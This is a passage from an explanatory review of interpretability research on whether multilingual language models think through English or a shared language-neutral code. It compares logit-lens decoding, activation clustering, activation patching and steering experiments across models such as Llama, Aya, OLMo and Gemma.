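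In translation tasks where English was neither the source nor the target, the logit lens gave English words high probability in Llama-2-7B, lower probability in Aya-23-8B and the lowest in Apertus-8B, an openly documented model trained on many languages. In open text, the continuations decoded with the plain logit lens were more English than the results on known-answer tasks suggested. The tuned lens moved probability towards the language of the prompt. The clusters also favoured that language, most clearly between halfway and three quarters of the way through the network.

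### How the verdict varies with the model

Bayazit and colleagues rank the models by accuracy on INCLUDE, a set of exam questions in 44 languages, as a stand-in for how multilingual each model is. The table combines findings from the word tasks and open text.

| Model | Accuracy on INCLUDE | Decoding with the logit lens | Activation clusters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 27.7% | English remains strong | some prompts look English, others like a third language |
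| OLMo-2-7B | 33.8% | a preference for English persists | one language clearly dominates at nearly every layer |
| Aya-23-8B | 40.1% | English is weaker | English rises for a time, then recedes |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 48.9% | English is still strong | the languages of the task already lead |
| Apertus-8B | 53.1% | little English in late layers | when the top language isn't the prompt's, it is almost never English |

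The logit lens would lead a researcher to report an English pivot in Llama-3.1, but the clusters would not. On Apertus, the two methods give similar averages, and both show little English.

A more multilingual model doesn't always show less English: Llama-3.1 scores higher on INCLUDE than Aya but shows more English. The ranking of models by multilinguality also depends on the measure. On parallel sentences in 21 languages, Aya needs 172.0 bits to encode the average line and Llama-2 needs 170.0, which makes Aya slightly worse. OLMo-2's clusters stay well separated throughout the network, whereas in Llama-2 and Aya the clusters' confidence drops near the start and recovers later. Bayazit and colleagues conclude that multilinguality alone can't predict the curves.

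Other changes mattered less. The curves for science and humanities exam subjects had much the same shape, and instruction tuning, the further training that makes a model follow requests, produced no systematic shift towards English. Using 21 candidate languages instead of nine lowered the probability of the leading language, as expected when probabilities that sum to one are spread over more candidates.

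### Agreement during training

Bayazit and colleagues followed OLMo-2-7B and Apertus-8B through ten checkpoints, from about 210 billion to 4 trillion training tokens, to see when the tools disagree. They compared the clusters with sampled continuations on sentences in 21 languages, and measured agreement as the share of prompts for which both methods rank the same language first. They plot agreement as curves without stating rates, and describe it as low throughout training for both models and especially low for Apertus.

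In OLMo, the clusters gave confident results from the earliest checkpoint, while the decoded language settled over the first 20% to 30% of training. The clusters seldom gave a language other than the prompt's a probability of 0.6 or more. Decoding did so moderately often, with a slow increase during training. In Apertus, the results of both methods changed sharply between about 20% and 40% of training, after which the leading language had a probability of about 0.9 in late layers. In both models, most of the change was in the last quarter of the layers.

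The low agreement in Apertus is compatible with the similar averages in the table, because agreement compares the two methods prompt by prompt. If one method assigns French to the first half of the prompts and Spanish to the second, and the other does the reverse, their averages are identical and their agreement is zero. Two methods that pick at random among 21 languages agree about 5% of the time, so in layers where neither method clearly favors a language, low agreement may mean only that neither has detected one.

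### What the clusters respond to

Decoding and clustering can assign different languages to the same state, and both can be right. In the invented example used for the tuned lens, a middle-layer state on the way to a French answer contained the concept of a flower, an English component and a marker for French output. The logit lens returned "flower" because the marker has no effect on the scores. Clustering would return French, because a cloud fitted to French text would contain the marker and one fitted to English text would not. The lens identifies the next word that the state favours, while clustering identifies the language whose text usually leaves the model in such a state.

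Bayazit and colleagues draw much the same distinction and caution that the tuned lens may show a low share of English because it is fitted to the final output.

The comparison doesn't test a weakness of the cluster method, which can discard information about the language of the text before fitting. Like Shani and Basirat, Bayazit and colleagues keep only enough principal components to explain 98% of the variance at a layer. Holmström and colleagues counted these components in their 21 models. In every model whose clouds overlapped heavily, only two components remained at the layer of greatest overlap, out of at least 1,024 dimensions. Classifiers trained to identify the language at such layers did no better than chance on the components that the method keeps, but were 96% to 99% accurate on everything it discards.

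Their overlap score is the share of tokens that fit another language's cloud better than their own. Qwen3-8B scored 0.90. With ten indistinguishable clouds, a token's own cloud would fit best one time in ten, so the score would also be 0.90. The result therefore looks more like an effect of removing language information before sorting tokens by language than evidence of a common code.

XGLM, the multilingual family whose ANC rose and then declined, is an example of the opposite error. The 4.5-billion-parameter model kept 1,702 components, and only 3% of its tokens fitted another language better, the same share as for the mostly English OPT-6.7B. Yet its transfer score was 0.55, compared with 0.41 for OPT. Its interlingual local overlap (ILO), which measures how much other languages mix into a token's five nearest neighbours, was also higher, at 0.44 compared with 0.15.

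The number of retained components can affect confidence as well as overlap. Suppose each component favours French over English by a factor of 1.1, and the method treats the components as independent and multiplies these factors. Two components then give French a probability of 55%, while a hundred give it more than 99.99%. Bayazit and colleagues treat components as independent within each language, while Shani and Basirat allow for correlations between them. A drop in confidence in early layers and a recovery near the end, as in Llama-2 and Aya, could therefore come from languages mixing or from the number of retained components falling and rising again. Reporting that number for each layer would distinguish these explanations, as would training a classifier on the discarded components.

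ILO did best in the comparison by Holmström and colleagues, with a rank correlation of 0.90 with transfer and an association that also held within families (p = 0.014). It doesn't establish that languages share a common code, because a French token surrounded by unrelated English tokens also counts as mixed. Holmström and colleagues recommend ILO as the measure that withstood their checks, but they do not call it validated.

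### Sorting the disagreements

Some of these conflicts arise because the tools measure different things. A conflict is of this kind if one can construct a case in which both results are correct. The opening example is such a case for CKA and retrieval, and the state with a French marker is one for the logit lens and the clusters. More data wouldn't remove the conflict. A claim such as "the model shares its representations" has to state whether it concerns the arrangement of most of the variance, the nearness of translations or the words that the state makes most likely.

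Other disagreements are statistical artefacts, which change with choices that should not matter. Divergence in mBERT appeared only with one combination of pooling method and similarity index, and it relied on a token that had barely any content in the early layers. The overlap of 0.90 in Qwen3-8B depended on discarding nearly all dimensions. To resolve such disagreements, researchers can repeat the measurement on the same hidden states with the doubtful choice changed, as Del and Fishel did.

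Tools can also disagree because of a property of the model itself. Normformer is the clearest candidate, because CKA was fairly high in its two sibling models but fell to about zero in two Normformers trained from different random starts. Something in its normalisation may create large directions that the languages don't share. OLMo-2 and Apertus are a less secure candidate. The same two tools showed a gradual change during training in one and a sharp change in the other, but each model has its own unembedding matrix and fitted clouds, and a difference in either could produce part of the contrast.

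The earlier mixing of languages that Bayazit and colleagues found using clusters can't yet be placed in any of these groups. It would be a finding about the models if the languages' representations still overlapped with all dimensions included, and an artefact if a classifier could identify the language from the components the method leaves out.

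## Testing a shared code by intervening on the model

Lenses, similarity indices and nearest-neighbour tests read hidden states without changing them, so they can't show whether the model uses the information they detect. For example, two models might both translate "fleur" into Chinese from a middle-layer state made up of the flower concept $c$, an English component $e$ and a marker $m$ for Chinese output. The first model's later layers use $e$ to find the Chinese word, while the second's use only $c$ and $m$. The logit lens returns "flower" for both models, and any other measure of these states also gives the same result for both. But removing $e$ and running the remaining layers would spoil the first model's answer and leave the second's unchanged.

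Researchers intervene in two main ways. Activation patching copies the state at position $i'$ of a source prompt $S$ into position $i$ of a target prompt $T$:

$$h_i^{(l)}(T) \leftarrow h_{i'}^{(l)}(S)$$

Steering adds a direction $v$, with strength $\gamma$, to the state that the model has computed:

$$h^{(l)} \leftarrow h^{(l)} + \gamma v$$

In both cases the later layers then run as usual, so any change in the output comes from the altered state. Causal basis extraction also edits the model's states, but only along directions that affect the tuned lens's output, whereas patching doesn't need a lens.

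### Swapping the language and the concept

In *Separating Tongue from Thought*, Dumas, Wendler and colleagues patched hidden states between word-translation prompts in Llama-2 7B. Each prompt gave five translated words and then a sixth to translate. In their example, the sixth word is "book", from German to Italian, in the source prompt and "lemon", from French to Chinese, in the target prompt. They copied the state at the last token, the quotation mark that opens the answer, from the source prompt to the target prompt one layer at a time, and averaged the results over 200 pairs of prompts.

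| Patched layer | Most probable answer |
|---|---|
| 0–11 | "lemon" in Chinese |
| 12–16 | "lemon" in Italian |
| 17–31 | "book" in Italian |

The output language therefore reaches the last position at around layer 12 and the concept at around layer 16. As a check, Dumas and colleagues used source prompts that paired random words in random languages, leaving nothing to translate. Patching from these prompts did not lower accuracy at layers up to 11, so the state at the last position contains nothing specific to the task through that layer. The middle band was narrower or weaker in Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and Qwen 1.5 7B, which suggests that language and concept arrive closer together in those models.

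The Italian "lemon" shows that one can change the language without changing the concept. This is compatible with a common code, but also with a model that stores a separate French "lemon" and German "book" and has a route from each input language to each output language. To tell these apart, Dumas and colleagues moved the patch to the last token of the word to be translated and replaced the states there from a given layer onwards. They took the average state for one concept over five language pairs, with input words in German, Dutch, Chinese, Spanish and Russian. If the state for a word is a concept part $z_C$ plus a language part $z_\ell$, the average keeps the concept:

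$$\frac{1}{5}\sum_{i=1}^{5}\left(z_C + z_{\ell_i}\right) = z_C + \frac{1}{5}\sum_{i=1}^{5} z_{\ell_i}$$

If each language had its own version of a concept, they argued, averaging the states across languages would produce an incoherent mixture. Instead, when they patched in the average, the model produced the right Chinese word for the concept, with higher probability than when they patched from a single German prompt. Seven models, from Gemma 2 2B to Llama 2 70B, showed this improvement. Averaging over five different prompts in the same language pair did not produce it. When the averaged states were patched into prompts that asked for a definition, the models wrote definitions about as good as, or better than, those they gave when asked directly.

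### Why an averaged state might work

The experiment is good evidence for a common code, but the gain from averaging could have other sources. One of the five input words was Chinese, the language of the answer, so a fifth of the average comes from a state computed on the word the model has to produce. This may make that word easier to find.

Separate codes also don't have to interfere with one another. Suppose each of five languages had its own vector for "lemon", all of equal length and at right angles. Their average would be 1/√5, or 45%, as long as one of them. Normalisation would restore the length, leaving each vector at 45% of its usual strength. If the later layers could map each language's vector to the Chinese word and these contributions added up, the total would be 5 × 0.45, or about 2.2 times the contribution of a single vector. Averaging over languages would then help and averaging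 over prompts in one language would not, which matches what Dumas and colleagues found.

Körner, Müller-Eberstein and colleagues (2026), in *When Meanings Meet*, removed the first problem by excluding English and both languages of the target prompt from the average. For translation from French to English, that left 42 language pairs. They tested 256 pairs of nouns on 26 training checkpoints of EuroLLM-1.7B, a model trained mainly on European languages, and counted an answer as correct only if the whole word matched. For most target languages, patched translation was at least as accurate as ordinary translation, even early in training. The evidence for a shared representation therefore doesn't depend on including the answer's language.

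They also checked the translations by hand and found that some of the gains did not come from better translation. The model tends to copy French words that are also English words, such as "coin" (corner). When the state comes from other languages, there is no French spelling to copy. Other gains came from words with several senses, such as "femme", for which the model gave "woman" and the word list had "wife". An average over languages can pick out one sense without containing a clearer concept. Scoring only the first token, as most patching studies do, can hide further errors, because "organ" and "organizer" may begin with the same token.

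These results don't show whether the model uses English as a pivot. If Llama-2 had turned every input word into its English equivalent by the word's last token, the five states would agree, and their average would work as well as the average of five language-neutral concepts. A model whose neutral concepts lie closer to English words would give the same result. Words that share an English translation, such as the German verbs "wissen" and "kennen" (both "know"), could distinguish these cases. If a state from "wissen" made the model write "saber" in Spanish and a state from "kennen" made it write "conocer", the model couldn't be relying on the English word alone. Dumas and colleagues used simple picturable words, and give "Waldeinsamkeit", a German word for the feeling of being alone in the woods, as an example of the kind of concept they left out.

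### Steering with English vectors

Schut and colleagues used steering to test whether the English words decoded with the logit lens influenced the output. For each of 72 words, they wrote ten sentences and ten open-ended prompts in English, Dutch, French, German and Mandarin. A topic vector is the difference between the states for sentences about the topic and for a contrasting set, such as "good" against "bad". They added a topic vector computed in one language to a prompt in another, along with a second vector to push the output towards the desired language. They counted steering as successful if the generated sentence contained the target word and didn't collapse into stuttering.

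In general, English topic vectors worked best in all four models, even better than vectors computed in the language of the prompt and the answer, and they worked across a wider range of layers. Schut and colleagues reported results only for the best layers, which can't explain the English lead because it gives every language its best chance. They conclude that the models choose content words in an English-centred space, since in a universal space vectors from all languages should steer equally well.

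That last step does not follow, because vectors from different languages can be unequally accurate estimates of the same direction. With only ten sentences per word, the model's weaker grasp of Dutch would make the Dutch estimate noisier. Splitting words into several tokens might also add noise, and under Llama 3.1's tokeniser the test words average 1.39 tokens in English and 2.12 in German. Topic vectors from different languages had a cosine similarity of about 0.8. If each vector consisted of a shared part and a language-specific part of the same size in every language, all at right angles, the shared part would account for 80% of the squared length. Schut and colleagues attribute some of the remainder to language, but some could be noise. Computing the Dutch vectors from more sentences, until they stopped changing, would show whether the English advantage remains.

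An English topic vector is the difference between two sets of English sentences, so anything common to all English text cancels. This leaves the concept and whatever is peculiar to that concept in English. A model whose middle layers contain no English words, but whose neutral concepts lie nearer to English words than to words in other languages, could therefore produce the same result. The experiment still counts against the idea that all languages have equal access to the common code.

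Schut and colleagues also mixed the states for the same question about a capital city in two languages, giving one a weight of $\alpha$ and the other $1-\alpha$. The language of the answer changed, while accuracy generally stayed between the levels for the two languages. This is consistent with a state that combines a representation of the fact with one of the language. All the models leaned towards answering in English. However, many capitals have the same name in several languages, so some answers could stay correct after mixing even without a shared code.

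They suggest two ways to reconcile their conclusion with that of Dumas and colleagues. A model may encode a concept in a language-neutral way but use a different representation when it generates text. Or the conclusions may differ because of the tasks, since translating a word has one right answer and continuing a sentence has many.

### Where the output language becomes fixed

Qian and Scherrer (2026), in *Language Defaults Before Content*, worked with whole sentences. They looked for sentences that a model translates well in one direction and badly in another, for example well from Russian to English but badly from Ukrainian to Chinese. They then copied the state at the last token of the good prompt into the bad one, at one layer and only before the first generated token. Four versions of the patch separate content from language:

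- The matched patch uses the good run on the same sentence.
- The shuffled patch uses a good run on a different sentence.
- The mean patch uses the average of all good runs, scaled up to the normal length of a state.
- The difference patch adds the average good state minus the average bad state, which is a form of steering.

They scored translations with chrF++, which measures overlap with a reference translation on a scale from 0 to 100. In Gemma 3 4B, when the good run translated into English, patching had almost no effect before layer 15. Between layers 15 and 16, the gain over the unpatched output, scored against the English reference, jumped from 8.0 to 28.5 points with the matched patch and from 7.8 to 28.5 with the shuffled one. The other two patches produced the same jump. Depending on the language pair, 68% to 94% of the patched outputs were in English, although the prompt asked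 for another language. The state at layer 16 therefore pushes the model towards English in general but carries no information about the sentence.

Content began to transfer one layer later. In pairs where both runs translate into the same language, the matched patch beat the shuffled one by 0.43 points at layer 16 and by 4.43 at layer 17. Output languages such as Russian, Chinese and Swedish transferred only at around layers 22 to 24, and only in a minority of outputs. Chinese replaced Khmer in 44% of outputs, but Russian replaced Ukrainian in 8%. The order was the same in two other models.

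| Model | Layers | Push towards English | Content | Specific non-English language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 34 | 16 | 17 | 24 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 32 | 18 | 19 | 28 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 32 | 13 | 14 | 24 |

In Llama the push towards English built up gradually over layers 10 to 13, so the first two stages are harder to tell apart.

In Qian and Scherrer's data, widely used languages in Latin script switch at layers 15 to 17, along with English. Italian would plausibly belong to that group, which could explain why the patch used by Dumas and colleagues switched the output to Italian before it changed the concept, despite the late onset for other non-English languages. Repeating the word-translation experiment with Chinese as the source prompt's output language would test this explanation, since the output should then switch to Chinese much later.

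Patching in a state from a prompt for English output shows when the request for English takes effect. This alone doesn't show that a prompt for Chinese output passes through an English phase, so it doesn't establish Qian and Scherrer's interpretation of the early push towards English as a default that the model later overrides. A model with language-neutral concepts and no English words in its middle layers could behave in the same way. The content result is also ambiguous evidence for a common code. Both runs have the same output language, so the patched state could carry the start of the translation in that language instead of a neutral meaning.

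The evidence for an English phase comes from the logit lens, applied to the same prompts. When the model translated from English into Nynorsk, one of the two written forms of Norwegian, the probability of English function words such as articles rose from 0.012 at layer 16 to 0.47 at layer 22, then fell to 0.03 by layer 33. Concepts being close to English words doesn't explain this well, since an article hardly expresses a concept. However, the source sentence was in English, so the function words may come from the source rather than from a pivot through English. Wendler and colleagues' prompts for translating between other languages don't have this problem.

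The timing of the lens readings is good evidence for the lens. In English-to-Russian prompts, Cyrillic tokens had a probability of 0.05 to 0.10 up to layer 23 and 0.38 at layer 24. In the Nynorsk prompts, the probability of Latin-script tokens began to rise at layer 16. Patching starts to change the output at these same layers. The unembedding matrix is the same at every layer, so a fixed bias in it can't explain why the readings and the model's behaviour change together. This agreement is only about scripts and layers, though, and doesn't confirm that the later layers use any particular English word the lens returns.

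### A signal one can read but not use

Qian and Scherrer also found features that distinguish two languages but have little effect on which one the model outputs. They extracted the features with a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites each hidden state as a sum of a few entries from a large dictionary. At layers 24 and 25 of Gemma, 50 features captured 91% to 95% of the direction that separates prompts for Swedish from prompts for Nynorsk, and of the direction that separates Russian from Ukrainian. Adding or removing the relevant features almost never changed the output language. Copying the whole state changed it in only 6% to 7% of cases, so the choice between closely related languages seems to depend on other positions or on several layers at once.

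A single added direction reproduced the push towards English, but editing the English-related features left the share of English outputs at 0% to 5%, compared with 76% to 97% for the full patches. A different feature dictionary might do better, and the autoencoders for Qwen and Llama reconstructed the states too poorly to support a firm conclusion.

*In-Context Learning Operates as Concept Subspace Learning* (2026) used a different method and also found the choice of output language in a small part of the state. Replacing 92 of 4,096 dimensions at layer 30 recovered 40.5% of the model's ability to choose the right language. Swapping such a subspace between two language rules succeeded in about two thirds of cases, while swapping everything else never did. The output language can therefore be a compact signal, separate from most of the state's content, as a shared code with a language marker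 requires. These results don't show whether the remaining content is language-neutral or English.

### Does alignment with English predict correct answers?

A reading measure would be more useful if it predicted which questions a model gets right. Kargaran and colleagues reported the best evidence so far, a correlation of 0.90 between retrieval scores and benchmark accuracy across languages. The link is weaker for individual questions. Ravisankar and colleagues found that alignment with English was usually higher for questions that Llama 3.1 8B answered correctly in both languages, but the difference was seldom statistically significant.

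One Hindi example shows how the measure can fail. A medical student fails a test by one point and keeps studying, and the model must choose between "she gave up" and "later, she passed the test". The lenient version of the measure counted the Hindi and English states as aligned, but the model chose the wrong ending in Hindi. Copying in the English state corrected the answer only at layer 30 of 32, where the state already contains the decision.

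They then intervened on all the questions that the model got right in English and wrong in another language. For Italian reading comprehension there were 148. They copied the English state at the second-to-last token of the prompt into the Italian run, one layer at a time. At layer 14 this corrected 102 of the 148 answers (68.9%). Some of these corrections might only transfer the answer's letter, so they also copied states from unrelated English questions with the same correct letter. For 61 questions (41.2%), only the matching English state corrected the answer.

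Giving the Italian run the English run's state at the second-to-last token shows that the later layers can use an English result. This is a little different from Ravisankar and colleagues' conclusion that alignment with English contributes causally to correct answers. By that token, the English run has processed the passage, the question and all the options, so its state may contain the content of the answer as well as a better representation of the text. The experiment therefore doesn't show that the Italian run failed because its own states were unlike English ones.

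Ravisankar and colleagues copied only from English, so their experiment doesn't show that English is special. Qian and Scherrer ran a similar experiment on 943 questions from the same test, and for 570 of them the copied states came from a correct run in Chinese, Hindi, Russian or Swedish. The matched patch at layer 17 of Gemma brought accuracy to 0.71, compared with 0.26 for the shuffled patch. Even if the matched patch corrected every question with an English source, it must also have corrected at least 52% of the others, so states from other languages can correct answers too. But unlike Ravisankar and colleagues, Qian and Scherrer didn't control for the answer's letter, so the effect could partly be a transfer of "B" or "C" and not of meaning. An experiment with several source languages and a control for the letter would show how much English adds.

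### Unusual states and simple words

Patching can create a state that the model would never produce on its own. For example, the last token of a prompt for Chinese output may encode Italian as the output language while the earlier tokens still specify Chinese. The later layers' response to this combination may reveal little about ordinary translation. Steering carries the same risk, and Schut and colleagues checked only for stuttering, which detects the crudest failures.

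Controls can at least show that an effect doesn't come merely from disturbing the model. *Cross-Lingual Alignment Without Joint Training* transfers facts about capitals between separate monolingual models. It compares the real state, rotated to fit the other model, with the unrotated state and with random vectors that have the same average and spread as real states but carry no fact. The experiment counts any rise in the probability of the transferred answer, however small, as a success, so a success shows influence but not necessarily that the model would change its answer.

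A successful patch shows that a state is sufficient to produce an output, but the model may normally produce that output another way. If a model has two routes to the Chinese word for "lemon", one through a neutral concept and one through English, patching the neutral concept could work even if the model usually relies on the English route. Removing the English component during ordinary translation would test whether the model relies on it. Bayazit and colleagues found that decoding and clustering often assign different languages to the same state. Removing the component that each method identifies would show which of the two, if either, affects the output.

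Most of the tests use concrete nouns or other single words. Qian and Scherrer use whole sentences but intervene only at the last token of the prompt, and they warn that a null result may mean that the signal is at another position. These experiments provide the least evidence about grammar, idioms and words without close translations, where languages are least likely to share a code.
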